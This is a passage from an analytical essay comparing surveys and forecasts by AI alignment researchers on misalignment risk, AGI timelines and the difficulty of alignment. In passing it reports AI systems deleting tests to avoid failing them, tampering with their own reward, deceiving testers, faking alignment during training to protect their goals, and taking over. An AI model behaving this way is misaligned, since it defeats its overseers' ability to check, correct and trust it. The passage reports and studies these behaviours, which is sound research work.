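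The survey's groups are far too small to rule out a real difference of about ten points. The organisations outside MIRI are also a poor test of the belief explanation, because of these only OpenAI represents a single kind of alignment research. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, and most respondents from the Future of Humanity Institute did not tick the technical research box.

The tick boxes are slightly more informative. Among people who named an employer other than MIRI, the ten who ticked only technical research had medians of 12.5% and 30%, while the seven who ticked only governance or strategy had medians of 10% and 15%. The technical researchers may have been more worried about misalignment, but the groups are too small for this to be more than a hint. The boxes also don't distinguish technical researchers who train models from those who prove theorems.

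In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute would put more than 10% on something close to the research question. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 eligible respondents (58%) did, or 6 of 14 without MIRI. Bensinger took the overall result as a sign that the field had changed or that the original claim had been too strong. However, five of the 19 answered exactly 10%, so the prediction would have been correct if it had said "at least 10%", with 16 of 19 (84%) meeting that threshold. Respondents outside MIRI disagreed largely about whether the probability was slightly above or slightly below 10%.

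### A larger survey without employers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021) ran a larger survey nine months before Bensinger's. They received replies from 75 of the 135 people they contacted at AI safety and governance organisations, a response rate of 56% compared with Bensinger's 38%. The organisations included MIRI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, but not OpenAI or DeepMind.

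Survey respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. There were five scenarios and a box for anything else. In the first, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world. In the second, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and people lose control to them. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The other two are a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse.

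The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but individual answers varied widely. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario, it would have been about 28 points. Respondents also reported low confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as sure as about the odds of a fair die).

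The answers also show that much of a risk estimate may have nothing to do with alignment. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50%, leaving half for war, misuse and scenarios the survey did not describe.

Clarke and colleagues published only a shortened version of their results, with no breakdown by organisation, so it is unknown whether the disagreement followed employers. Bensinger asked whether people who thought one scenario likely tended to favour particular others, and Clarke replied that the correlations were weak. Stronger correlations would be likely if the field had split into a few blocs with shared views of the future. Clarke cautioned that respondents had skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have hidden some of the pattern.

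Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, according to one of the survey's organisers, so a breakdown by employer would not have shown much about MIRI.

The same organiser reported that respondents put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Bensinger's respondents had a median of 30% for misalignment alone, and even those who named an employer other than MIRI had a median of 26%. This is odd, because the overall estimate also includes misuse and war and so should be higher.

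The two surveys went to different people and used different answer formats. Bensinger had respondents write in a number, whereas Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. With MIRI left out, the two surveys' medians differed by 16 points. That is more than the 11-point difference between OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute on the misalignment question, so a gap between employers has to be a good deal bigger than 11 points to deserve much trust. MIRI's median was 44 points above that of respondents who named another employer, and the two groups' answers did not overlap. Open Philanthropy's median was 27.5 points above the Future of Humanity Institute's, but only four people from Open Philanthropy answered, and the two groups' answers overlap heavily.

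### Estimates since 2021

Later polls mostly give a single figure for one group. For example, the median risk estimate was 70% among staff of the AI safety company Conjecture and 25% among people at a 2026 summit on existential risk, but neither poll compared employers.

The closest thing to a newer comparison concerns beliefs about automating AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and sorted them by type of employer. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would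 lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

So beliefs about AI can differ by type of employer. But 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and they were not chosen for being alignment researchers.

Individual researchers have become much more willing to state their estimates in public. In September 2026, Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The 2021 survey had no number from DeepMind, but Nanda has given at least 10% for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI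 reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams's 70% can't be compared directly with the 30% that was OpenAI's highest answer in 2021, because the 70% assumes that nobody slows AI down, while the 2021 answers allowed for the chance that somebody would. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers have adopted MIRI's view. Estimates also depend heavily on the time limit. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median fell from 10% to 5% when the question covered only the next 50 years. And people who give a newspaper a number usually think it is worth hearing, so colleagues who would have said 2% mostly go unrecorded.

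## Expected dates of AGI

If expecting AGI soon leads people into prosaic work, prosaic researchers should expect AGI earlier than foundational ones, and the gap should be large compared with the disagreement within each camp. No published survey seems to report AGI dates by research method. AE Studio, a software company, asked alignment researchers about AGI within five years, but a question with a single cut-off can't show how far apart the two camps' dates are. The rest of the evidence comes from groups that mix methods and from a few individuals, and they don't all mean the same thing by AGI.

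### How definitions change the date

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees when they expected AGI. They defined it as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers have adopted it. Those roles include physical jobs such as construction and hairdressing. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because robots seemed likely to be the limiting factor.

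The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses milestones that do not require robots. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The group uses "AGI" only for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

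These milestones can be far enough apart that the choice between them changes the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, but they put only 35–65% on Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Reading the first forecast as "AGI in 2027" would overstate their confidence.

Forecasters also have to decide whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns in AI development. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that the group had been unclear about this, since its published materials implied an adjustment for slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The group now forecasts AI development at the fastest technically feasible pace. A researcher who expects governments to halt AI for ten years could agree with every technical judgement in that forecast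 and still name a much later date. Researchers also differ in how hopeful they are about government action, so if a survey doesn't specify whether to allow for slowdowns, a gap in their timelines could reflect a disagreement about politics.

### The summit survey

Fifty-nine attendees let the summit's organisers publish their answers. The median respondent thought AGI would be 50% likely by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The earliest answer was 2027 and the latest was 2045. Forty-eight people also named the year by which they thought AGI would be 25% likely, and the median was 2030.

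The summit's organisers published no breakdown by research method, but the spread of answers can be used to estimate how hard it would be to detect a gap between the camps. Suppose prosaic researchers expected AGI two years sooner on average, and dates within each camp followed a bell curve with the same spread as at the summit. A randomly chosen prosaic researcher would still name a later year than a randomly chosen foundational researcher about 35% of the time. A survey would need roughly 54 people from each camp to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and it would be difficult to find that many foundational researchers willing to answer.

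Individual forecasts span a wider range of dates than the medians do. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. Two people whose medians differ by a couple of years can therefore hold almost the same view.

At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. This is the opposite of the simplest version of the belief explanation, which pairs an early date with a manageable problem. The link is weak, though. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so the date accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk. In a sample of 59, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. Part of the correlation may also come from the wording, because the risk question covered only the years before 2100 and a later AGI leaves less time for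 a catastrophe.

Expected AGI dates correlated with some spending preferences. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into each of several areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average answer for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

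This is the closest the summit data come to showing that timelines affect what people support, but respondents were comparing misaligned AI with other risks, such as a permanent authoritarian state, on which 43 of the 59 wanted more spending. Someone who would move money away from misalignment would presumably take it from both prosaic and foundational research. The question was also loosely worded, and one commenter guessed that some people had imagined the whole budget growing while others had imagined dividing a fixed one.

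The same commenter objected to how the organisers had described the group, saying the guests came mainly from one circle close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The commenter guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The reading list also included memos by prominent members of the circle arguing for more work on people using AI to seize power. Respondents then ranked this work as a priority.

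One organiser replied that an event about existential risk would naturally attract people with such views, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter implied. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, many guests probably answered before reading them, and many had thought about these questions long before the summit.

That reply applies better to spending priorities than to dates. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, so a survey of leaders will mostly miss them. A third compared the summit with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. That commenter read a graph as showing that half of those researchers gave median dates for full automation between about 2045 and some year after 2120. They answered an earlier survey with a different definition,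 but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of decades.

The summit probably had few attendees from outside the circle. A commenter listed MIRI's researchers among five groups with their own ways of thinking about AI risk, and an attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The survey's narrow range of dates therefore can't show that foundational researchers expect AGI at similar times.

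### Conjecture's staff

Conjecture (2023) surveyed its staff in April 2023 and received 23 replies, 18 of which included a date for AGI. Respondents used the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and could adjust a curve to show how likely they thought each year was. Their median dates ranged from 2027 to 2035, with clusters at 2030 and 2035. Metaculus users were forecasting 2031 at the time, and the company warned that its staff had probably anchored on that figure. Respondents were much less sure about late dates than about early ones. The median year by which they thought AGI was 75% likely was 2039, but one respondent gave 2300.

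Conjecture staff gave much higher risk estimates than the summit's respondents, but most of those who gave dates for AGI chose years well within the range of the summit's answers. The median Conjecture respondent gave a 70% chance of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, because people fail to control advanced AI. With misuse included, the median rose to 80%. The summit's median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. The two surveys were almost three years apart and defined AGI differently, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but there is little sign that the more worried group expected AGI at a different time.

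A commenter on Conjecture's survey objected that its results were weak evidence about the real danger from AI. Conjecture's founder, Connor Leahy, put the risk at about 90%, as the commenter recalled, and had started the company specifically to work on alignment in a world with very short timelines. Employees tend to share their founder's views, so the results would probably have been the same whether or not AI was dangerous.

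This objection is a good reason not to raise your own risk estimate after reading the survey. But it is also evidence that beliefs affect where researchers work, since Leahy's employees may have joined Conjecture partly because they expected AGI soon. Their timelines may not have influenced their choice of research method, though. The replies came from people across Conjecture's teams, and a company founded on the expectation that AGI will come soon still has to decide what kind of research to do.

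### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how hard alignment is, so comparing their forecasts of AI progress is a useful test of whether optimism about alignment goes with short timelines. In November 2021, they discussed the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher and Christiano at 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

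Yudkowsky and Christiano had not agreed on every detail. Yudkowsky at one point spoke of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. In 2025 Christiano published fuller terms in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and would get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the questions or report the best of a hundred attempts.

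In July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). The market resolved in December, and Christiano confirmed that the AI had succeeded. He had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which neither company's model did.

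Christiano had proposed in advance a way to score the forecasts. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, doubling the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit. Christiano later dropped the suggestion that observers should literally change their weights by this much, because neither man had thought carefully about the Olympiad.

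Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic forecaster, expected faster progress and did better. That doesn't fit the view that optimists about alignment are the ones who expect AI soon. But this was only one forecast about one competition, and Christiano gave several reasons for his low number that had little to do with AGI. He first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, and raised his estimate after looking up past problems and the scores needed for gold. He thought people often overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines, and he had competed in the Olympiad himself. Yudkowsky had also picked the forecast he disagreed with most. Still, Christiano did not mainly blame these biases for his error, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

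Christiano and Yudkowsky probably differed more about how progress happens than about when AGI will arrive. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, and he guessed that Yudkowsky had a broader range of outcomes in mind. Someone who expects occasional leaps will put more probability on a surprising result in any particular year. Christiano had also offered to bet, at 25%, that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky could win such a bet only close to when he expected the world to end, which made it hard to find a fair test. A commenter remarked that people tend to confuse slow timelines with smooth progress because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

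### Forecasts by individual researchers

Two researchers who have both worked at MIRI have publicly disagreed about timelines. In the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes Abram Demski as giving about a 50% chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the following 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075, but warned that the numbers were rough guesses.

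Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about the ideas that AGI would need. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search and which people mostly don't have yet. He points out that language models perform poorly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than a person does. Demski accepts both observations but doesn't think either limit will last. Companies had already changed their training methods twice when the old ones seemed likely to stall, first by training on people's judgements and then by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Demski also thinks that AI could speed up research while it still lacked some human abilities, and that AI developers, unlike alignment researchers, can fail and try again.

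Demski also describes being influenced by colleagues, expecting superintelligence to take decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen but less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. More recently, Demski had leaned towards the shorter dates, partly because of a new kind of reasoning model from OpenAI and partly because of Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*. If colleagues influence other researchers in the same way, their conversations alone could produce a gap between the camps.

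Geoffrey Irving is harder to assign to a camp because his work on training methods in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge is prosaic, but much of it is theoretical. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. In an interview recorded on 29 June 2026 and summarised by Reed, Irving said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thought that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

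In a 2026 comment on the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, put the chance of AI taking over within ten years at about 35%. An AI can't take over before it exists, so this estimate implies at least about a 35% chance that an AI capable of taking over will exist by about 2036.

The table also lists recent statements from forecasters and company leaders. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Digg reported that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, sees a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026).

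| Person | Kind of work | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Foundational | 2023 | AGI with effects on the world as large as humanity's | 3–10% within 10–15 years; 50% by about 2075 |
| Abram Demski | Foundational | 2025 | General intelligence that rapidly improves itself | About 50% by 2029 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Prosaic, partly theoretical | June 2026 | Superintelligence | Could arrive by 2028 or 2029 |
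| Buck Shlegeris | AI control | 2026 | AI takeover | About 35% within ten years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | Company leadership | 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
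| Shane Legg | Company leadership | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

The two foundational researchers, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, disagree the most, with medians 46 years apart. Demski's date is close to Irving's and Hassabis's, and Benson-Tilsen's is far from everyone else's. The kind of work these people do is not a reliable guide to their timelines. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have also called AGI plausible by 2030, which is compatible with every row of the table.

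Seven rows are too few to show that the camps agree, however. Benson-Tilsen and Demski published a dialogue because they disagreed, so including them probably makes the foundational camp look more divided than it is. People with unremarkable timelines have less reason to write about them. The table also has no numerical median from anyone who mainly trains language models to behave better, which is what most of the field's staff do. The camps' timelines could easily differ by a few years without the table showing it.

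Benson-Tilsen partly fits the explanation that camps differ because of their beliefs, since he expects AGI late and wants more slow research. But he also makes two arguments for that research that even someone who expects AGI soon, with a median of 2035, could accept. The first is that alignment is too hard for anyone to solve within five years, so people who can't help if AGI comes that soon should work on whatever would help in 20 or 50 years. The second is that funders who all expect AGI early will each pay for the same few urgent projects and leave the slow ones with nothing.

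### How dates moved during 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared successive forecasts by people who used roughly similar definitions of AGI. From 2023 to 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

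Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the later dates to disappointments in 2025. Reasoning models had not generalised as well as people hoped, AI agents were too unreliable to use, and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop, although it was on trend. Within two months of this low point, programmers were handing whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. AI companies' revenue then grew extremely fast, and an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Wiblin adds that since 2021, people's moods about AI have swung somewhat independently of the technology.

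The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened the group's timelines only slightly, and Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

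Most of the November change came from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that the factor would be that high by November.

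Forecasts have differed by occupation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected much less progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Field and colleagues likewise found academics more sceptical than company researchers. Since many prosaic researchers work at AI companies, part of any gap between the camps' dates could reflect where they work.

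Surveying the groups at different times could also create a false gap. A survey that reached prosaic researchers in November 2026 and foundational researchers in March could show the prosaic group expecting AGI a year or more sooner, even if the two groups had always agreed and both had moved their estimates earlier between those dates.

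## Agreement on the separate reasons why alignment may be hard

Researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't divide neatly by the methods they use, so if beliefs explain the choice of method, beliefs about difficulty must explain more of it. In 2021, MIRI's staff gave much higher risk estimates than OpenAI's, but a risk estimate combines answers to at least four questions. Will the serious problems show up while AI is still too weak to do much damage? Can developers control the goals that training gives a system? Will capabilities advance faster than the methods for keeping a system aligned? Can companies and governments cooperate well enough to wait for a solution?

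Two people can agree on most of these questions and still have very different estimates of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires bad answers to all four, and a pessimist gives each bad answer a 90% probability, given the ones before it. The pessimist's risk estimate is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A second person who agrees on three of the questions but gives only a 20% probability to serious problems staying hidden would estimate the risk at 0.9³ × 0.2, or about 15%.

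### The DeepMind team's ratings

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, which gives 43 numbered reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants", but its points are specific enough that people can accept some and reject others.

Two months later, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the arguments from "agree" to "disagree". Victoria Krakovna, who ran the exercise, published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The raters were anonymous, and the tables list the answers to each argument in order from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether the same people disagreed each time. Some raters used Yudkowsky's text, and others used summaries of a sentence or two.

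The team listed 9 arguments as having the most agreement, 4 as having the most disagreement and 16 as the most controversial. Its members had the same employer and did similar research, yet they were divided on more than a third of the list.

The arguments the raters accepted are mostly about how AI systems behave. For example, they agreed that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, although one rater thought this depended on how carefully people monitored it. The four they rejected are mostly about how people respond to the danger. In these, Yudkowsky claims that the danger has to end with one decisive act, that researchers confuse two different approaches to alignment, that he knows no way to teach others to notice lethal problems for themselves, and that a world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now.

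### Inner goals

Yudkowsky's sixteenth argument is that training a system on an exact, simple score doesn't produce a system that is trying to achieve that score. The team largely agreed. The only rater who commented thought the claim was too strong, because training usually does push a system's goals somewhat towards the score, even if it doesn't automatically produce the right goals.

The seventeenth argument is that today's methods offer no general way to put particular goals into a system, or to check that they are there. One rater on the team agreed because the tools for looking inside a network were still inadequate, while two mostly disagreed because interpretability research might produce better ones. Someone can therefore accept Yudkowsky's diagnosis and still be fairly hopeful if they expect interpretability research to go well.

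In April 2026, people were still arguing about this in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. One commenter wrote that nobody has a public technique that gives good reason to think a language model cares about the world itself rather than the signs of success it can see. Another replied that newer models delete a program's tests to avoid failing them less often than older models did, so developers must have some influence. The second commenter accepted that nobody knows which preferences a model has and that nobody can reliably choose them, but still denied that these two problems add up to an extra theoretical obstacle.

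### Early warning

The team widely agreed with Yudkowsky's argument 14, that some problems may naturally appear for the first time only when a system is already dangerous. It was divided on argument 13, which sounds almost the same but claims that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence will not naturally appear at safe levels of capability.

The raters' comments explain most of the difference. Two raters mostly agreed with argument 14 but thought researchers could still study the problems early by building similar examples in safe settings. One rater gave examples that already existed, such as systems that tamper with their own reward. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that researchers now call such deliberately misaligned models "model organisms", after fruit flies and other species that biologists find easy to study. The ratings don't cover whether an artificial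 example resembles the real problem closely enough.

### Sudden gains

The fifteenth argument is that fast capability gains are likely and may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later and shorter version of the case, begins with the similar claim that AGI able to do science would vastly outperform people immediately or very quickly.

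The raters who commented on this argument agreed with it to different extents. One agreed, expecting AI development and the world to become very strange soon after AI reached roughly human level. A second mostly agreed, but pointed out that fast progress need not be discontinuous. A third doubted fast gains were likely, but accepted that they would cause the damage Yudkowsky described.

The distinction between fast and discontinuous progress has since become more important. In an interview that Wiblin summarised, Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said that an intelligence explosion could make progress very fast in calendar time while capabilities still grew smoothly relative to computing power and labour. Developers could then predict how capable the next model would be, but they would have less time to prepare for it.

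Christiano, long the best-known advocate of gradual progress, now seems to think it could be fast. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which Christiano put only 40% on a slow takeoff by his own definition, where output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. According to *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano warned on a podcast in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky on speed, though it doesn't commit him to expecting sudden jumps.

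### A decisive act or cooperation

The team disagreed most strongly with the claim that someone must use an aligned AGI to perform a "pivotal act", a large action that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. The raters agreed that the period of acute risk has to end, but not that a small group has to end it with a single action. One thought people could better use an AGI to explain the risks of misalignment, improve regulation or speed up alignment research.

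The raters were divided on whether the world could simply decide not to build AGI. Three of the four who commented were unsure. One of these expected worldwide cooperation to be very difficult, but thought cooperation among Western AI labs was feasible and might provide enough time.

Views on whether cooperation will succeed affect views on the technical questions. One rater agreed that weak AI would not be enough to end the danger, but only "assuming" that cooperation fails. Another commented that people could use narrow AI to help them cooperate. Two more of Yudkowsky's arguments, that useful abilities spread into dangerous ones and that developers must operate a system capable of killing everyone, got agreement "conditional on" weak AI not being enough. Someone who is hopeful about politics can therefore set aside much of the technical case without finding a mistake in it, because a less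 powerful system would be enough and should be easier to align.

### The team's cruxes

From the most controversial arguments, the team drew seven questions whose answers seemed to divide its members:

1. How powerful does an AI system, or a plan, have to be to save the world?
2. Is global cooperation so hard that it would take an AGI with powerful new technology to make it work?
3. Will developers know how capable their models are?
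4. Will capabilities grow smoothly?
5. Will AI become useful for alignment or cooperation before it becomes good at advanced deception?
6. Do capable systems tend to become consequentialist, choosing whatever actions best achieve a goal, and how hard would it be to avoid extreme versions of this?
7. How much more will an aligned AGI cost than an unaligned one?

The first two are largely about politics and strategy, and someone could change their mind about both without learning anything new about neural networks.

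On the fifth question, Krakovna judged more than a year later that models' ability to deceive lagged a little behind their usefulness for alignment work. The evidence since then is mixed. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. That model did not deceive well enough to avoid detection, but testers cannot count the deceptions they miss.

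### What the ratings leave open

The eight raters belonged to one team and presumably chose to take part, and nobody at MIRI rated the same list. The exercise therefore compares eight people's views with one pessimist's arguments, not the views of two camps. Krakovna hoped that other groups would repeat it, and a few people asked for the template, but she found no sign that any group had. Yudkowsky's list also contains only reasons to expect disaster, so the ratings don't show how far the raters accepted reasons for hope.

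The ratings also combine agreement with an argument and views on how much it matters. The team noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but thought it mattered less for the risk than Yudkowsky did, and many of these answers ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". With a single score, "mostly agree" could come from someone who is very worried or from someone who thinks the argument is true but unimportant. Krakovna later wanted someone to rerun the survey with separate scores for the statement and its implications.

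In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna named misaligned power-seeking as her central worry and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%. Yudkowsky has a similar central worry but thinks failure is nearly certain.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. On seven of Yudkowsky's claims, his position was close to that of the DeepMind team:

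| Yudkowsky's claim | DeepMind raters | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Mostly agreed | Agrees |
| Training on a score does not make a system pursue that score | Mostly agreed | Agrees |
| Many problems will not appear until AI is dangerous | Divided | Thinks researchers can study important ones in advance |
| Fast gains are likely and may break many safeguards at once | Divided | Expects fast change, but not sharp jumps |
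| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Divided | Thinks it very hard, but less hopeless than Yudkowsky does |
| Someone must perform a pivotal act | Mostly disagreed | Disagrees |
| A world that survives probably has a plan by now | Mostly disagreed | Disagrees |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Christiano published first, and some of the DeepMind raters referred to his disagreements by number in their comments. Another researcher commented under his post that they had privately written a list of objections to Yudkowsky and found eleven of them in Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. If some were, fewer researchers reached these views independently than now express similar ones.

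Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but not because he sees fewer problems. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He named ten technical difficulties from a report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and judged that about half were missing from Yudkowsky's list. He thought the missing ones were, if anything, more important.

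The main disagreement is over what people can learn before the first critical try. Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on that try, but disagrees that earlier experiments and failures will teach them nothing. He thinks the real problem is that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to learn the lessons. He also thinks AI will speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", because society has put very little effort into it.

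In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that many people think he is pessimistic because he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, and calls this "flatly false". A big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody seems to be working on the technical challenges he considers central. Christiano also believes that relatively few researchers work effectively on the problems that matter most, though he and Soares disagree about the field's prospects. Some of the gap between MIRI's risk estimates and other people's may therefore come from different expectations about what researchers will work on.

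### Company researchers in 2025 and 2026

Shah, Hubinger and Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, all do empirical research on large language models. They agree that the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about whether people can align superhuman ones. Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that this is because researchers can still follow what current systems are doing. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), and Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), give the same reason.

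Shah and Hubinger reach different conclusions from this shared starting point. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but he hasn't seen a convincing argument that it is the default outcome. Hubinger thinks alignment may be about as hard as the Apollo program, and that the evidence so far does little to rule this out.

At the beginning of 2024 Hubinger described three ways in which training could go wrong and estimated how likely each was to prove catastrophic:

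- Learning to predict text might produce a misaligned model by itself (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character from among those that a model can imitate (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own, which would behave well during training to protect those goals (20–25%).

By November 2025 Hubinger had cut the first estimate to 1–5%, because much larger models had still not turned into agents just from learning to predict. The third risk remained the most worrying, though companies had barely started that kind of training. If the three risks are independent and the other two estimates haven't changed, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is roughly 29–39%.

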